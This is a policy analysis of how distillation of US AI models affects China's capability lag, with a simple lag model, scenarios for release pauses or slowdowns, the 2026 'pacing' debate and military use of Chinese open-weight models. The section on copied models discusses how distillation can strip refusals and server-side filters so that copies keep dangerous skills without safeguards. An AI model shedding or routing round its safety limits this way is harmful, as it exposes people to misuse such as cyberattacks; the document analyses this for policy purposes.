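In one example, the US leader gains 14 points a year and releases each model after two months, and a follower needs three months to collect data and train. If the follower does no research of its own, it trails by $(28+42)/12 \approx 5.8$ points, or five months of the leader's progress. If its own research adds 6 points a year, it trails by 4.3 points.

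The 14 points come from Epoch AI's trend, but both delays are guesses. The release delay can change the answer a lot. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum discussion from before Kimi K3, puts the gap at under two months by release dates, but at about six months including the time Anthropic had Mythos internally.

Copying some skills may take less than three months. scaling01 notes that K3 came out 49 days after Claude Opus 4.8, 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that needed three months to copy a model would not have learned from any of them, but one that added a quick final round of supervised fine-tuning could have used at least the two Claude models.

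The model also assumes that copying makes the student as capable as its teacher, which rarely happened in the experiments. That may be one reason K3 was about five months behind public US models instead of three. Another assumption puts the follower at a disadvantage, because it treats the follower's own gains as adding nothing once it copies the next US model, as if that model already had them all.

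### If the leader releases, withholds or slows down

The table applies the formula to three choices the leader could make. The last two rows show the gap a year after the change.

| What the leader does | Follower only copies | Own research adds 6 points a year | Own research adds 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps releasing | 5.8 behind | 4.3 behind | 3.3 behind |
| Stops releasing better models | 16.3 behind | 10.3 behind | 6.3 behind |
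| Slows to 7 points a year but keeps releasing | 2.9 behind | 1.4 behind | 1.3 ahead |

As long as the leader keeps releasing models, all three followers improve at the leader's rate of 14 points a year. Copying lets a follower with slow research stay only a few months behind. Without copying, the follower whose research adds 6 points a year would fall another 8 points behind every year.

If the leader stops releasing better models, the follower that only copies reaches the level of the last public model after three months and stalls there. The followers that do more than copy keep improving, but more slowly than before. Withholding models would work only if every leading US company held back its best ones, since a follower can copy any model that is still available.

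A slowdown produces a very different result. The follower that only copies stays five months behind, which is now worth 2.9 points, and it can't take the lead. But a follower whose own research is faster than the slowed leader's can. It copies the last model from before the slowdown, which comes out two months later, and adds 10 points a year from then on. It draws level after $t$ months, when

$$10(t-2) = 7t, \quad\text{so}\quad t \approx 6.7$$

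If US companies cut off all copying on the day they slow down, the follower starts 3.3 points behind and gains 3 points a year, so catching up takes about 13 months instead of seven. If they cut it off a year earlier, the follower starts 7.3 points behind and needs about 29 months. So a government that wanted to slow AI development safely would do better to stop the copying well in advance.

### Passing the teacher

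A developer that only copies may become somewhat more capable than its teacher. In the 2015 paper that named distillation, Hinton and colleagues trained one speech-recognition network on the combined predictions of ten others. It classified 60.8% of short slices of sound correctly. A network trained the usual way classified 58.9% correctly, and the ten together classified 61.1%. The distilled network did better than an ordinary network of the same kind because the ten it learned from made different mistakes.

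A developer copying an agent can do something similar by sending every task to several US models and keeping only the trajectories that pass the tests. If two teacher models each solve 60% of the tasks and their failures are unrelated, together they solve $1 - 0.4^2 = 84\%$. The real figure would be lower because leading models fail on many of the same tasks. The US security agencies listed eighteen models for Moonshot alone, so Chinese developers may well be combining teachers already.

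Reinforcement learning (RL) can improve a student model much further. Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. After RL through games against versions of itself, its move-choosing network won more than 80% of games against the version that had only imitated people. Go has a clear winner, but agent work is often harder to score. A student should surpass its teacher most easily on tasks such as bug fixing, where tests can check the result.

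K3's lead over Fable 5 in building web pages would be an example if K3 did learn from Fable 5, which is still disputed. The ceiling applies only to companies that do nothing but copy, and none of the leading Chinese developers does that.

### The debate over slowing down

In September 2026, leaders of several US AI companies called for "pacing", or deliberately developing AI more slowly than they could so that safety work can keep up. A common objection is that China would catch up. China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as fearmongering, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Singer thinks Beijing may change its position if Chinese companies start to see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

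The usual figures for China's lag don't resolve this objection. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap would be if US companies slowed down. They separate homegrown capabilities, which come from Chinese chips, talent and data, from US-derived ones, which come from sources such as smuggled chips, distillation, bought RL environments, espionage, returning researchers and help from US models. They single out distillation because it plausibly has a significant influence and seems relatively fixable.

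The lag model partly supports them. Distillation affects how soon a follower could overtake a slowed leader (seven months versus 29), but whether the follower can overtake at all depends on its own rate of research. Smuggled chips and bought environments raise that rate directly, so they may be the bigger danger in a long slowdown, and they are harder to stop.

Estimates of how much US-derived inputs help Chinese developers vary widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese "fast follow" plan that uses smuggled chips and stolen technology to keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. By that estimate, smuggling and theft would shorten the gap by about three years, but the estimate doesn't separate out the effect of distillation, and the measured gap is already less than a year.

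In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) assumes that distillation could be very powerful. He calls the US lead in research "functionally illusory" if China can erase it by distilling models, stealing weights or copying secret methods. He trusts instead the US advantage in computing power, which he puts at about nine to one and which Chinese companies can't copy in these ways.

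Parrack estimates that a leading US company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their AI models were equally good. It could therefore limit its research to China's speed and use the remaining computing power for safety and security without falling behind. He adds that the United States could run roughly nine times as many AI workers as China even if their models were equally good.

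In the lag model, if a US leader improved at the follower's rate of 6 points a year while copying continued, the two-month release delay would keep it just one point ahead. Copying would therefore erase most of its lead but would not let the follower overtake it. Parrack's argument holds up fairly well even with distillation, but it depends heavily on the computing ratio. The Federal Reserve figures that Just Security cites put that ratio at only about five to one, which would leave the United States less room to slow down.

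Anthropic says in a post about AI leadership in 2028 that Chinese developers have come close to US models only because of their talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. If that's right, closing the loopholes and stopping distillation would widen the US lead and leave more time to slow down.

Its chief executive, Amodei, rejects a full pause but argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work without sacrificing that lead. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and repeated that the United States should seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

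Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

These steps give China very little. Six weeks without any progress would set Anthropic back 1.6 ECI points, but its other research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. At the current rate of progress, three days amount to about 0.1 points. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up, because it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

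Lifland thinks making AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead, so the slowdown would probably require an agreement with China. Distillation hardly affects that conclusion, because even the four- or five-year gap that Astral Codex Ten describes for a world without smuggling or theft might not be long enough.

### Copied agents as research tools

A country that is behind in AI may do research faster if it copies a good coding agent. Wildeford and Bearman argue that a country that catches up this way starts using AI to improve AI from a stronger position than it could have reached on its own.

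Suppose a copied agent makes the follower's research 20% faster, raising it from 6 to 7.2 points a year. While the leader keeps releasing better models, this speedup reduces the gap only from 4.3 to 4.0 points. The effect is larger a year after the leader stops releasing them, when the gap is 9.1 points instead of 10.3. If the leader slows to 7 points a year, the follower improves slightly faster than the leader but would need about six years to overtake it.

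If copied agents doubled the follower's speed, however, the follower would overtake that slowed leader in about five months. How much agents speed up research therefore matters a great deal, and experts disagree about it. Amodei wrote in September that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation.

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI is more cautious, saying in Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, that the measurements OpenAI and Anthropic have published aren't strong evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration is close. He was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex had been doubling every month, but some of that growth may just be work that moved from ChatGPT.

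A Chinese developer can also get much of this help without distillation. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude directly for engineering work, and anyone can run the best open-weight models. A copied agent is most valuable if US companies cut off access, because the developer can still use the copy after losing Claude.

Developers need chips to run agents, regardless of who trained them. Epoch AI says Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing last year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so it could run many more agents and test more of their ideas. But Parrack's figure of 1.9 for the US research advantage assumes that both sides have equally good AI models, so the advantage would be larger if copying stopped and Chinese agents fell behind.

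### Spread through open weights

Once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, other countries can get the model almost immediately. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after the launch, and nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. A country that can't train a leading model can then run one on its own machines, without an account that a US company could close.

By Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by 84 days in early December. Without Chinese models, other countries would therefore be roughly three months further behind if they could use only Ergo. Distillation can explain only part of that difference, since some of K3.1 Pro's ability came from Moonshot's own work.

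Capabilities also spread back to the United States, where developers build products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao reported in July. Fedasiuk writes that Chinese models now handle most of the world's AI workloads, which seems high if that includes ChatGPT and the other big US apps.

Militaries have a particular reason to want open weights, which they can run on computers with no outside connection. Wildeford and Bearman summarise research on two countries.

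- In China, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covered more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the military issued in 2023 and 2024. The military wanted AI for command, cyber operations, reconnaissance and targeting, in some cases using DeepSeek models. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found military documents asking for tools built on DeepSeek models, and pilot projects already under way.
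- In Russia, military developers are adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese open models for use in Ukraine, according to CSIS, another Washington think tank. They use them on isolated computers to process intelligence, analyse reconnaissance and model the situation on the battlefield.

Just Security says Jamestown has documented dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models. SCSP finds documented state use or research involving DeepSeek and Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot.

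This is good evidence that Chinese open models reach armed forces, but much weaker evidence that distillation is the reason. A request for proposals shows what an army wants to buy, and the CSET study covers years before most of the reported copying of agents. SCSP illustrates a path from a US model through a Chinese copy to government use, but says it hasn't traced the whole path for every model.

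Without distillation, the Russian developers would probably still use Qwen, though a somewhat weaker version of it. The difference may matter little for sorting intelligence reports, but it would matter more for long cyber operations, where a few months of progress have recently produced large jumps in skill.

### Whether copied models lack safeguards

US officials also worry that copying transfers a model's abilities without its safety training. Just Security cites research suggesting that distilled models can keep substantial capabilities with weaker limits on their use. This could happen because copiers throw away refusals, which don't show how to do a task, and because the filters on a US company's servers don't become part of the distilled model.

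But when those filters work, they also keep some dangerous skills out of the copier's data. The bigger problem is ordinary skills that people can misuse. An agent that learned from harmless Claude sessions to find and fix bugs can also look for bugs to exploit, and it may not have learned when to refuse.

Before publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October. The company gave up some performance for safety, which counts against the claim that Chinese developers simply leave safeguards out.

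The precaution had a fairly small effect, since K3.1 Pro still scored far above K3's 33%. Anyone with the weights and suitable data can also restore some of the missing skill through training. US open-weight models have the same weakness, so publishing the weights may matter more here than distillation.

Weak safeguards on Chinese models could lead to weaker safeguards on US models. Wildeford and Bearman point out that several AI companies judge a release by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what people can already get. If a Chinese open model already helps hackers, a US company can argue that its own model adds little risk and release it with weaker safeguards.

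### The risk of overrating China

Wildeford and Bearman draw a comparison with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when the United States overestimated Soviet missile production and planned its defences badly as a result. Overestimating how independent Chinese developers are could cause a similar mistake.

This mistake is easy to make because, in the lag model, a follower that only copies and one whose research adds 10 points a year are 2.5 points apart while the leader keeps releasing. Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3 is 5 points wide, so it would be hard to tell them apart from one ECI score. If US companies stopped releasing better models, the difference would be 10 points after a year.

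Overestimating China could lead the United States to reject a slowdown it could safely make, or to race against a rival that would stall without US models. But if US officials believe that copying is the main reason Chinese models keep up, they may expect cutting off access to stop Chinese progress, and then slow down too much. K3.1 Pro improved on K3 after US companies had tightened their defences, which suggests that tighter defences may not stop Chinese progress.

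In 1961, US analysts settled the question of how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had by counting launch sites in satellite photographs. Outsiders have no similarly direct way to measure how fast a Chinese developer advances through its own research. The best evidence available to them would be how much its models improve in the year after it loses access to new US models.
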